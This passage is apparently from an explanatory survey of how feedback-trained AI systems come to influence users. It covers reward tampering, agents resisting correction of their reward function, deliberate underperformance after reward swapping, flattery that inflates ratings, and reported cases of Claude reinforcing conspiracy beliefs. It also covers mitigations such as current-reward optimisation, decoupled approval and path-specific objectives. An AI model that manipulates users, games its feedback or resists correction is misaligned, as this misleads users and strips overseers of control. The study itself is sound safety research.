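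The researchers also examine whether participants' outcomes are associated with particular manipulative cues from the model. These associations could make the cues seem less effective than they are, because a model might use more pressure on people who resist it. To find out whether feedback training increases manipulation, researchers would have to run the same experiment on a model before and after that training.

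People's answers can even change while their underlying preferences stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such changes for a benign purpose. To infer a reward function from people's choices, developers need a *preference model*, an assumption about how people's choices depend on their reward function, such as one that includes the Bradley-Terry formula. If people choose differently from how the developers assumed, the learned reward function will be wrong. The researchers therefore tried to make people's choices fit the assumption.

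Suppose two people agree that a robot should collect coins on its way to an exit. In one clip, the robot collects three coins but ends up in a dead end. In the other, it collects only one coin but makes the best move at every step. Someone who compares the coins will choose the first clip, and someone who compares the quality of the decisions will choose the second. If we persuade the person who compared coins to compare decisions instead, her answer will change even though she still wants the same thing from the robot.

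Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this: showing people the information needed to apply a particular preference model, training them to follow the model, and changing the wording of the question. Showing the information requires already knowing the true reward function, so this method only demonstrates that the idea can work. Changing the wording brought people's answers closer to the chosen model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

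The problem these experiments address matters less for most language models, because training usually treats a whole reply as a single step, and different preference models then give much the same result. But the experiments show why a change in ratings isn't enough to establish that preferences have changed. If a chatbot's users start to reward confident answers, they may have come to value confidence, or they may have started to interpret "Which reply is better?" as a question about style.

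### Whether the changes last

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that conversations had already affected people. They used a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and searched for users who adopted a false belief or said they regretted something they had done on Claude's advice. They then checked how users had rated conversations with such signs in the collection of rated conversations:

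| What the conversation appeared to do | Share of the December sample | Thumbs-up rate compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Give the user a false belief | 0.048% | Higher |
| Lead the user to act against their values | 0.018% | Much lower |
| Lead the user to a value judgment that wasn't theirs | None found | Much lower |

These percentages correspond to about 720 conversations with signs of false beliefs and 270 with signs of regretted actions. Some users ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of conspiracy theories that Claude had supported, and most of them went on believing the theories. Others sent their partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude, and immediately regretted it. A typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition".

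As in Bob's case, training on the high ratings for false beliefs would reward Claude for convincing people. The low ratings for regretted actions are less informative. The researchers identified many of these cases because users expressed regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

All these estimates are uncertain. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 could produce a rate of about 0.05% without any real cases, although the examples suggest that some are real. But Sharma and colleagues could count only people who revealed the effect in the same conversation. Someone who regretted a message a month later, or never realised that a belief was false, might not be counted. The researchers therefore think their figures probably underestimate how often such effects occur.

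The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. This rise might seem to show people changing over time. A shift in subjects can't explain all of it, because the share also rose within the subjects where such conversations are most common.

But Sharma and colleagues didn't follow individual users, and the people who left ratings may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. Better models could have contributed too, by making fewer simple errors. With fewer thumbs-down ratings for those errors, conversations about personal problems would make up a larger share of ratings even if they were no more common than before. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases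 to fully explain it.

Randomised trials can measure lasting effects more directly. Sharma and colleagues cite two from 2025, one led by Hannah Rose Kirk and the other by Lennart Luettgau, that studied the psychological effects of sustained interaction with AI. Neither found discernible long-term benefits to people's well-being. The title of Luettgau's paper says that people "readily follow" personal advice from AI, so a system can affect what people do without making them better off. But these findings about well-being don't show whether people's preferences changed, because people can come to want different things without becoming happier or unhappier.

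A direct test would randomly assign people to use one of two versions of a chatbot, only one of which had learned from users' ratings. Participants would rate the same set of replies from other systems before they started, after a few weeks of use, and several months after they stopped. If the groups' ratings differed only right after use, the chatbot probably affected people's moods or how they answered. A difference that remained months later would be much better evidence of a lasting change. Researchers would still need to check participants' beliefs, because someone who still believes a false claim about her sister could keep giving different ratings even if her preferences hadn't changed.

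## Removing the incentive to influence the user

Harmful influence is hard to catch after training, as Williams and colleagues found with chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings. Developers could change the training so that influencing the user doesn't increase the system's reward. They could count only immediate rewards, evaluate future outcomes with the system's current reward function, learn the reward from a source the system can't alter, or ask people to rate actions the system didn't take.

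### Shortening the planning horizon

An assistant that needs two months to get its user hooked on games has no reason to start if its training counts only tonight's rating. Some researchers therefore recommend short planning horizons. Others have found cases in which influence pays within a single step, and YouTube explored a *longer* horizon partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

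- The system can learn more kinds of influence. If it takes ten steps to influence someone, a system that trains on five-step episodes never gets to do it.
- Influence has more time to repay its cost, since changing someone often means giving up some reward at first.
- The total includes more of the harm that influence does later, provided the harm eventually lowers the reward.

From the third step on, the gains from influencing Bob make up for the initial loss, so a shorter horizon protects him, but only while he is in his natural state. Once he believes the conspiracy theories, he would rather see another one than be left alone, so even a system that plans only one step ahead will keep showing them to him.

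The theorem described earlier implies that, with enough time, even a small gain per step outweighs a large loss. Suppose the system loses 200 points in total by changing someone's mind, and every later step then earns one point more than the best average it could get without the change. Influencing the person gives the system a higher total if more than 200 steps remain after the change.

Clickbait works the other way round, because its benefit comes first. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, it earns more than ordinary news at the time but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. We can illustrate this with made-up scores:

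| | Score for news | Score for clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 5 | 8 |
| Disillusioned user | 1 | 0 |

Suppose clickbait leaves the user disillusioned when she sees the next item, and news restores her trust. A system with a horizon of one step shows a trusting user clickbait, because it earns 8 points and news earns 5. The system then has to show her news for 1 point to restore her trust before it shows clickbait again, so it averages 4.5 points per item, whereas showing only news would earn 5. With a longer horizon, the system can take into account that clickbait gains 3 points now and loses 4 on the next item.

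Even then, the system can gain by ending a session with clickbait, because the total doesn't include what happens next. Over ten items, the best policy is to show nine news items and then clickbait, which scores 53 points instead of 50. Developers can avoid this by having the system replan at every step and always look at least two steps ahead. With these scores, it would then show only news. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also let a recommender learn to make its users addicted, which takes many steps and may bring high rewards for a long time.

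Sometimes influence pays only at horizons of intermediate length. In an example from an appendix by Carroll and colleagues, the system must either influence a person at every step or never do so. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each time. We could think of a game that is tedious to learn, fun for a while and finally a chore. If we number the steps from 0, the total for influence over a horizon $H$ of more than two steps is

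$$-20 + \sum_{t=2}^{H-1}(11 - t)$$

| Horizon | Total for influence | Total for inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −11 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |
| 20 | −11 | 20 |

Influence earns more at every horizon from 6 to 15 and less at every other horizon where it is possible. (A table in the same appendix lists a reward one point lower from the third step, which would narrow the range to between 7 and 12.) A developer who checked horizons of 3 and 20 would find no incentive to influence the user at either, and might wrongly conclude that a horizon of 10 was safe. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the best policy switches between influence and inaction with each step added to the horizon, though they don't expect many such cases in practice.

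Short horizons also discourage influence that people want. A tutor trained to maximize only September's ratings would have no reason to make a student prove formulas, even if the student would be glad of it by June.

The length of a system's horizon can also be hard to determine. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how much the user would watch over the whole session. Each choice was a single step, but the prediction depended on what the system would recommend afterwards. Developers might deploy such a system, record what users watch, retrain the predictor on those records and deploy it again. Each round improves the choices, given how the system behaved in the round before. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same policy as training with a horizon of a whole session. They add that accurate predictions are hard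 to get, that users and content change between rounds, and that real recommenders also filter and re-rank their choices.

The same could happen with a chatbot. Its developers might score each reply by the rating the user gives at the end of the conversation, and retrain the chatbot in rounds, as Meta retrained Llama 2. The chatbot could then learn to influence the user early in the conversation to get a higher rating at the end, even though the developers never set a horizon longer than one reply.

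Even a single reply may be enough to influence the user, because a compliment can raise the rating of the message that contains it. Williams and colleagues trained models that learned harmful behaviour with horizons of only one or two steps.

### Tracing the paths from action to reward

Another approach keeps the long horizon but removes the route by which the agent earns reward through influencing the user. Everitt and colleagues look for such routes using *causal influence diagrams*, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

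An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and the result would increase its reward. It can therefore have such a goal for a variable only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through the variable, to a reward. Such a path makes the goal possible but not certain, because an arrow shows only that one thing *can* affect another.

In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, let $A_t$ be the robot's action at step $t$, $S_t$ the positions of the objects, $w_t$ the settings of the implemented reward function and $R_t$ the reward. An ordinary agent can affect its next reward by two paths:

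$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to w_2 \to R_2$$

The left path runs through the objects, as the designer intended. The right path is tampering, because the robot changes what the objects are worth.

To remove the tampering path, developers can use *current-reward optimisation*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. At each step $k$, the agent predicts what would happen under different plans and scores every prediction with the settings it has at that moment:

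$$\text{ordinary agent: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; w_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-reward agent: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; w_k)$$

Here $m$ is the last step. The agent can't affect the settings $w_k$, because they are already in place when it acts. It gains nothing from making rocks more valuable tomorrow, since it scores tomorrow's outcomes by today's settings.

But changing the settings can still affect what the agent itself does later:

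$$A_1 \to w_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

An agent that takes this path into account has a reason to protect its settings. At the start of the gridworld example, the settings wrongly reward rocks. Such a robot leaves the parameter squares alone, but it also avoids the user, whose correction would make it stop collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. The agent therefore resists accidental changes as well as corrections.

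The alternative is an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function. It plans as if it would choose all its later actions by its current settings, even though it will use whatever settings it has then. No path runs from its action through $w_2$ to the rewards it is planning for, so it has no reason to change or protect its settings. In the gridworld, the robot doesn't avoid the user, gets the correction and then gathers diamonds.

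However, the robot is indifferent to the correction, so it doesn't seek it out. If the user stood far from its route, it would collect rocks until someone reached it. Such an agent may also undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and removing them after a correction.

The guarantee assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect an assistant's reward settings and trusted it more when they liked what they found, the assistant could have a reason to change those settings. The guarantee also assumes that the reward function scores the state of the world and not its own settings.

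### Current rewards when the user is part of the world

Everitt and colleagues say that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to the reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning to train a recommender, which still learned to polarise its simulated users. Its reward function was fixed, so there were no changes to ignore. Instead, its recommendations changed users' interests, which affected their clicks and therefore its reward.

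To remove the incentive to change the user's preferences, developers would have to score future recommendations by a model of what the user likes *today*. For example, a user might rate an evening of Spanish practice 4 and an evening of games 2, but after two months of games she would prefer games and rate them 5. An assistant that got her hooked on games would still earn only 2 per evening, compared with 4 for Spanish, because her later ratings wouldn't count.

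This resembles optimising initial reward, except that the starting point moves forward at every step. The assistant would therefore stop pushing Derek to be a poet once he was unhappy as one. But if his ambition returned, the assistant would start encouraging him again, and he could go back and forth indefinitely. The moving starting point also does not prevent reward lock-in if Bob already believes the conspiracy theories.

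The assistant also still has an incentive to change Derek, as it did under initial reward. Its action can affect Derek's mind, which affects the state of the world and therefore the reward. Current-reward optimisation does not remove this causal path, because it removes only the path through the reward function.

RLHF in rounds has some of this protection. Developers usually keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy on it, so the policy gets no extra reward in that round for influencing the people who will give the next round's feedback. But if flattery raised people's ratings in the data used to train the reward model, the reward model will reward flattery too.

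### Learning from something the system can't steer

A system that protects its current reward function or ignores changes to it doesn't plan for learning more about what people want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. It illustrates the danger with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to do well in than medicine, so success is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker and only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

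Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child then chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. They show that an agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss under every reward function it is considering. If asking the mother took away 5 points whichever career followed, the child would still ask her, because 10 − 5 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet losing 5 points makes the child worse off as either a banker or a doctor.

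A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy changes the reward function the agent should expect to end up with. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and whatever has happened so far,

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi']$$

where $R$ is the reward function it will have learned by the end. A process is *uninfluenceable* if a fact about the world determines the reward function and the agent only finds out what that fact is:

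$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the complete record of the agent's actions and observations, and $\mu$ is one way the world could be. The agent's actions affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but they don't affect which reward function goes with each $\mu$.

The child's situation can fit any of these definitions, depending on what the parents might say:

| What the parents might say | What the choice of parent does | Kind of learning |
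|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Reveals their shared view | Uninfluenceable, so also unriggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | May change the answer, but the child can't predict how | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Selects the answer | Riggable |

To see why the middle case is influenceable, consider a world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother, banking is certainly the goal to learn, so banking would have to be correct in this world. If the child asks the father, medicine would have to be correct in the same world, and no single fact about the world can make both correct.

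Unriggability alone does not prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and it should earn a point if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it will earn the point if its *opponent* wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because it is much easier to lose on purpose than to win.

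A recommender could influence its users in a similar way. Suppose it thinks a new user is equally likely to prefer jazz or opera, and it can reverse her preference, whichever it is. Reversing it would change what she likes but leave her expected taste unchanged. Under an uninfluenceable process, the reversal wouldn't change the reward, because her original taste would still determine it.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that tries to satisfy the intended reward function and treats feedback only as evidence about it. In their diagram, feedback can affect the rewards only through the agent's later actions. The agent therefore has a reason to make the feedback more informative, but not to make it more favourable.

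For example, suppose an assistant is estimating whether its user enjoyed games before it arrived, and its initial estimate is 50%. Someone who enjoyed them rates an evening of games 5 with a probability of 0.9, and someone who didn't does so with a probability of 0.1. After a rating of 5, the estimate should rise to 90%. But if the assistant has hooked the user on games, she will give a 5 with a probability of 0.9 whether or not she enjoyed them before, so the rating is no evidence and the estimate should stay at 50%.

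Somebody has to supply these probabilities, because the assistant never observes her original preferences and can't check how a hooked user's ratings relate to them. If the designer forgot that users can get hooked, the assistant would become 90% confident based on a rating it had caused. It would still have no reason to hook her deliberately, because its model wouldn't include that possibility. But it might hook her by accident and then misunderstand what she wanted.

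### What is left to learn from

An uninfluenceable process needs a fact that the system can't change. In the gridworld, that fact is the designer's intended task. It is less obvious what that fact would be for a person whose preferences change.

We could have the assistant serve the user's preferences as they were on a particular date, such as the day she installed it. The assistant can't change those past preferences, though it may have to learn about them from what she says much later. But anything she came to value after that date would not count. For example, if a student started using an AI tutor in September, her approval in June would count only as evidence of what she had wanted in September, even if the tutor had since helped her understand why proofs matter.

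We could instead ask what feedback the user would have given if the system had followed some harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues call this the counterfactual reward function. In the gridworld, the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there. A robot that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the settings would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers diamonds from the start. For a chatbot, developers might estimate this feedback from similar people who hadn't used it.

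This approach doesn't require the designer to specify how feedback from a manipulated user relates to her true preferences. But the system may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy. After a month, a user might realize that a chatbot's jokes annoy her and ask it to stop. If the harmless policy was to say almost nothing, she would never have heard the jokes or complained about them.

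The system can learn about the preferences the user held at a past date, would have held under a hypothetical history, or would hold as an idealised self. Once somebody has chosen one of these targets, uninfluenceable learning can stop the system from influencing the answer, but it doesn't determine which target to choose.

Uninfluenceable learning can also give the system too much reason to find out what the user prefers. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates a user about her preferences. A milder version might send her questions all evening. The researchers suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with an agent that ignores future changes to the learning process, so that the agent would have no reason to stop people from replacing that process if it caused problems.

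### Rating an action the system didn't take

Feedback is easiest to corrupt when a person rates the same action that is influencing her. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the two. At each step, their method works as follows:

1. The system draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It carries out one of them.
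3. A person rates the other, judging how good it would be in the same situation.
4. Training adjusts the probability of the action the person rated.

The person's rating should reflect an action's long-term consequences, so training needs to optimise only one step at a time. Having a person rate each action before the system carries it out would be a simpler way to get the same protection, since an action can't affect an earlier rating. But the system would then have to wait for a person at every step, whereas decoupled approval lets people rate actions later.

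Suppose a plain reply deserves a 5 and a flattering one deserves a 2, but flattery puts the user in such a good mood that she adds 10 points to any rating:

| Reply the user receives | Her rating of the plain reply | Her rating of the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 2 |
| Flattering | 15 | 12 |

In ordinary training, she rates the reply she received, so the flattering reply scores 12 and the plain one 5. With decoupled approval, the reply she rates is chosen independently of the one she receives. If the system is equally likely to choose either reply, the plain one averages 10 and the flattering one 7. The plain reply leads by 3 points, as it would without the change of mood.

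The general result follows the same reasoning. Let $a$ be the action taken in state $s$, let $k$ be the action the person rates, and let $\delta(s,k)$ be its uncorrupted rating. The action taken leads to a new state $s'$, which adds some amount $c_{s'}$ to whatever rating the person gives. Training changes the policy $\pi$ in proportion to the rating, and the average change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

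$\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make $k$ more likely. We can separate the last two factors because $k$ and $a$ are independent. The final factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the adjustments cancel out on average. The corruption therefore disappears from the average update, although it can make individual updates noisier.

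This can work even if the person doesn't recognise tampering. In the example, she doesn't need to know that flattery raises her ratings. Methods that depend on people spotting and penalising manipulation can fail when a system finds a kind they don't notice.

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, the simulation with movable blocks that Kumar and colleagues built. Agents trained with it avoided tampering, unlike standard reinforcement learning agents, and still performed well on the task. This is good evidence that the method works with neural networks in a fairly complex environment. But the approval came from a program built to rate actions correctly by their long-term results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could give such ratings.

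### When influence changes what people prefer

The proof also assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every action. A good mood might come close to this, but a change in preference doesn't. Suppose the assistant proposes games with probability $p$ and Spanish practice otherwise. To keep the calculation simple, suppose an evening of games changes the user's ratings immediately but only for that evening:

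| What the assistant does | Her rating of Spanish practice | Her rating of games |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish practice | 4 | 2 |
| Games | 1 | 5 |

With decoupled approval, the average ratings are

$$\text{Spanish: } 4(1-p) + 1p = 4 - 3p \qquad\qquad \text{games: } 2(1-p) + 5p = 2 + 3p$$

Games get the higher average when $p$ is above one third. If the assistant rarely proposes games at first, training will push it towards Spanish. If it initially proposes them half the time, training will push it towards games, and each increase in $p$ will strengthen that pressure. Decoupled approval therefore protects the original preference only if the assistant doesn't change it too often at the start.

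Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption don't meet their assumption. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no method can learn from feedback that an agent is free to corrupt in any way at all. If the system could turn every rating into a 5, the ratings would contain no information about what the person wanted.

Chatbots pose a further difficulty because a user has to read a reply to rate it, and reading a flattering reply or a misleading argument is what influences her. By contrast, a person can rate a robot's plan to push a block without the robot pushing it. Decoupled approval could still help with the effects of earlier messages, if those effects raised all the user's ratings equally. If an outside annotator rated the replies, the user's mood wouldn't affect the ratings, but the annotator might be just as easy to flatter.

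### Influence without a motive

A system can change people even if doing so doesn't increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The best policy doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but its random messages could still affect the people who read them. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an influence incentive, but it isn't an instrumental goal under the path rule because no path to the reward runs through the person.

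A more ordinary example is an assistant that picks a podcast for its user every morning, using the scores she gave on the first day. It gets no reward for changing her opinions. But she liked podcasts about crime, and after six months of them she may be afraid to walk home at night. Everitt and colleagues leave such side effects for future work.

Researchers who remove the incentive to influence users generally assume that accidental influence will do less harm than influence a system has learned to use to gain reward. This is plausible in many cases, because accidental influence needn't push people in the direction that raises ratings, and training won't refine it. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the assumption failed in a simulated recommender built by Farquhar and others, who were proposing path-specific objectives, a way to remove the incentive.

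Developers can also reintroduce the incentive when they choose which model to release. Suppose they train twenty versions of a chatbot, none of which has an incentive to influence its users. Their side effects will still differ slightly, and some versions may happen to make people easier to please. If the developers let users try all twenty for a month and release the one rated highest at the end, they will favour those versions.

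## Limiting influence by comparison with a world without the system

A system can change its users even if its training gives it no reason to, but users also lose interest in hobbies, recover from bad moods and change their politics for reasons unrelated to the system. To isolate the system's influence, developers can compare how a person's evaluations develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing.

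Carroll and colleagues define this comparison formally. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of cognitive states that a person passes through over $H$ steps. Under the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, each possible sequence has some probability, and together these probabilities make up the person's *natural reward evolution*. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes them:

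$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

By this definition, a system can influence people by keeping them as they are, for example by showing more conspiracy theories to someone who already believes them. The definition doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, since a tutor who gets a student to like proofs and a person who flatters her both influence her.

### Scoring outcomes as if the person had not been affected

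Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what condition it should be in and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be wrong for a developer to rank them at all. Their approach therefore gives a system no credit for changing users' beliefs, rather than rewarding it for giving users the right ones.

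At each decision, the developer chooses a default action $\bar a$, such as doing nothing, and predicts how the delicate state $Z$ would develop after it. The system then scores each action $a$ it is considering by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward the system would get if it took action $a$ now and followed policy $\pi$ afterwards, while $Z$ developed as it would have after $\bar a$. The rest of the world still responds to $a$. A recommender therefore gets credit for an article that the user would have enjoyed anyway, but none for enjoyment that depends on the recommender having changed her.

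In an example from the paper, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points. If the developer treats the person's position as the delicate state and holds it fixed in the calculation, the agent predicts that the short way will stay blocked whatever it does, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way.

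Using the current situation as the baseline for comparison is riskier when the delicate state is a user's mind. If Bob came to believe the conspiracy theories by accident, the system would start its next comparison from Bob's new beliefs and keep him a believer, as current-reward optimisation would.

The *natural-shifts* objective of Carroll and colleagues avoids this by following a single imagined course of development from the beginning:

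$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

This objective scores each step as the person would have scored it at that time if the system had never acted, averaged over the cognitive states they might have been in. If Bob starts out influenced, influenced Bob scores only the first step and natural Bob scores the rest. The best policy shows him the theories once and then stops, whereas optimising initial reward would keep him a believer for as long as the system ran. The objective also suits Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, if he would have come to question his unhealthy ways of thinking by the spring without the chatbot, because from then on it would have to satisfy the Charlie who questions them.

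However, the system acts on the real person but is scored by the preferences that person would have had without its influence. In the earlier clickbait example, if inaction means showing news, the user would have stayed trusting and scored each clickbait item 8. The system therefore shows her ten clickbait items and counts this as 80 points. The real user is disillusioned after the first item, so she gives it 8 and the other nine 0, for a total of 8. Ten news items would have earned 50 from her. The objective would also push Derek into poetry, since he would have kept his ambition if the system had left him alone.

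Path-specific objectives also require the delicate state to be what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that a system that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand influences from many directions. That seems more plausible when the system is a news feed than when it is a chatbot that someone confides in for hours every day.

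Their own simulation is an unstable case. It uses a recommendation environment that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow more interested in the topics they see, and those who click come back more often. Training repeatedly replaces the worst recommenders in a population with copies of the best. This favours recommenders that have made their users more predictable, as in the example of the twenty chatbots.

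Farquhar and colleagues scored the recommenders in training using the preferences that users would have had under a default. They tried three defaults: a random recommender, a rule that slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step, and preferences frozen at their starting values. Across 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted even when a recommender chose articles at random. Accurate recommenders sped up the drift because they kept showing people the same topics.

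### Predicting the change before release

All of these methods require developers to know how a user would have developed without the system, but developers never see the same user both with and without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't isolate such effects beyond a single step, so developers need a simulation or extra assumptions.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning the simulation from records of what a platform showed its users and what they chose. The model predicts a user's preferences at the next step from her history. A fixed formula, from the same family as Bradley-Terry, converts these preferences into the probability that she picks each item on offer. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable, so it doesn't require direct observations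 of preferences.

Developers can then test a recommender before releasing it. The model predicts the user's preferences, the new recommender offers some items, and the model simulates the user's choice. That choice is added to the user's history, and the process repeats.

The researchers tested this on simulated users because they could compare the predictions with true preferences only in simulation. They collected 10,000 histories of ten steps each, using 7,500 to train the model and the rest to check it. The model predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules for how the users changed. It also forecast well how preferences would evolve under a random recommender.

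That forecast matters because the researchers use the random recommender as their stand-in for natural change. Ideally, they would ask how a person's preferences would evolve if she could see and process all the available content herself. Nobody can collect such data, and random recommendations at least stop the recommender from steering her. The new recommender then trains on three scores at each step:

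$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{new}} \;+\; \nu_1\,(x_t \cdot u_0) \;+\; \nu_2\,(x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}})\,\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks, and $x_t \cdot u$ measures how well it matches a set of preferences $u$. The formula scores the item against the user's preferences under the new recommender ($u_t^{\text{new}}$), her initial preferences ($u_0$), and the preferences she would have had under random recommendations ($u_t^{\text{rnd}}$). The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two scores count, and in the experiments all three counted equally. An item that appeals to the user only if her preferences have changed does badly on those two, so they act as a penalty for changing her preferences.

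These are the average totals over ten steps for recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users:

| Recommender | Match with current preferences | Match with initial preferences | Match with natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

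The simulated users all started with similar tastes. Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender shifted those tastes a long way, towards ones that made the users' choices easier to predict. With the penalty, their preferences stayed much closer to where they had started and to where random recommendations would have led them. The researchers describe the loss in engagement as slight, but the match with current preferences fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which a company that sells advertising might not accept.

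The higher scores in the last two columns show that the penalty worked as a training signal, but not that users were better off, because the researchers judged the recommenders by the same scores they had used for training. The researchers also designed the environment to reward changing users' preferences.

A real platform would have to train and test its recommender on the learned model. When the researchers did this, the penalised recommender's three scores added up to 15.52 on the true users, close to the 16.05 it reached when trained on them directly. The model was less reliable for the unpenalised recommender, predicting a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it greatly underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one, which developers would most need to catch.

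### Forbidding influence, or asking every self

Developers could go further and rule out influence altogether. The *constrained real-time* objective in the later paper by Carroll and colleagues adds up the scores the person gives at each step, but allows only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H) \mid \pi\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

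This protects Bob and Derek, but in most of the paper's examples it allows only the policy of doing nothing. It would be even stricter in practice, because the cognitive state includes beliefs. If a user asks when the pharmacy closes and the chatbot tells her, she knows something she wouldn't have known if it had stayed silent, and this changes how she will judge a reminder to leave the house.

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits some influence. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

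$$V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Inaction always passes, so they add a condition to select a better policy where one exists. The chosen policy must be *Pareto efficient* among those that pass, meaning no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. They call the combined rule ParetoUD.

Only inaction passes in Bob's case. Natural Bob gives ten steps without influence a total score of 100, and each step of influence lowers that total by 110. A single conspiracy theory therefore brings it down to −10, and influenced Bob's enthusiasm can't make up for the loss.

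Some influence does pass in the case of the student who gave her AI tutor a 2 in September for asking her to prove a formula, and a 5 in June. Suppose she would also score being given the answer, and having no tutor at all, as follows:

| | No help | Asked for a proof | Given the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September student | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| June student | 1 | 5 | 0 |

To keep the model simple, suppose a single proof is enough to change her view for good, and she would never change it otherwise. The totals over ten lessons are then:

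| Policy | September student's total | June student's total | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
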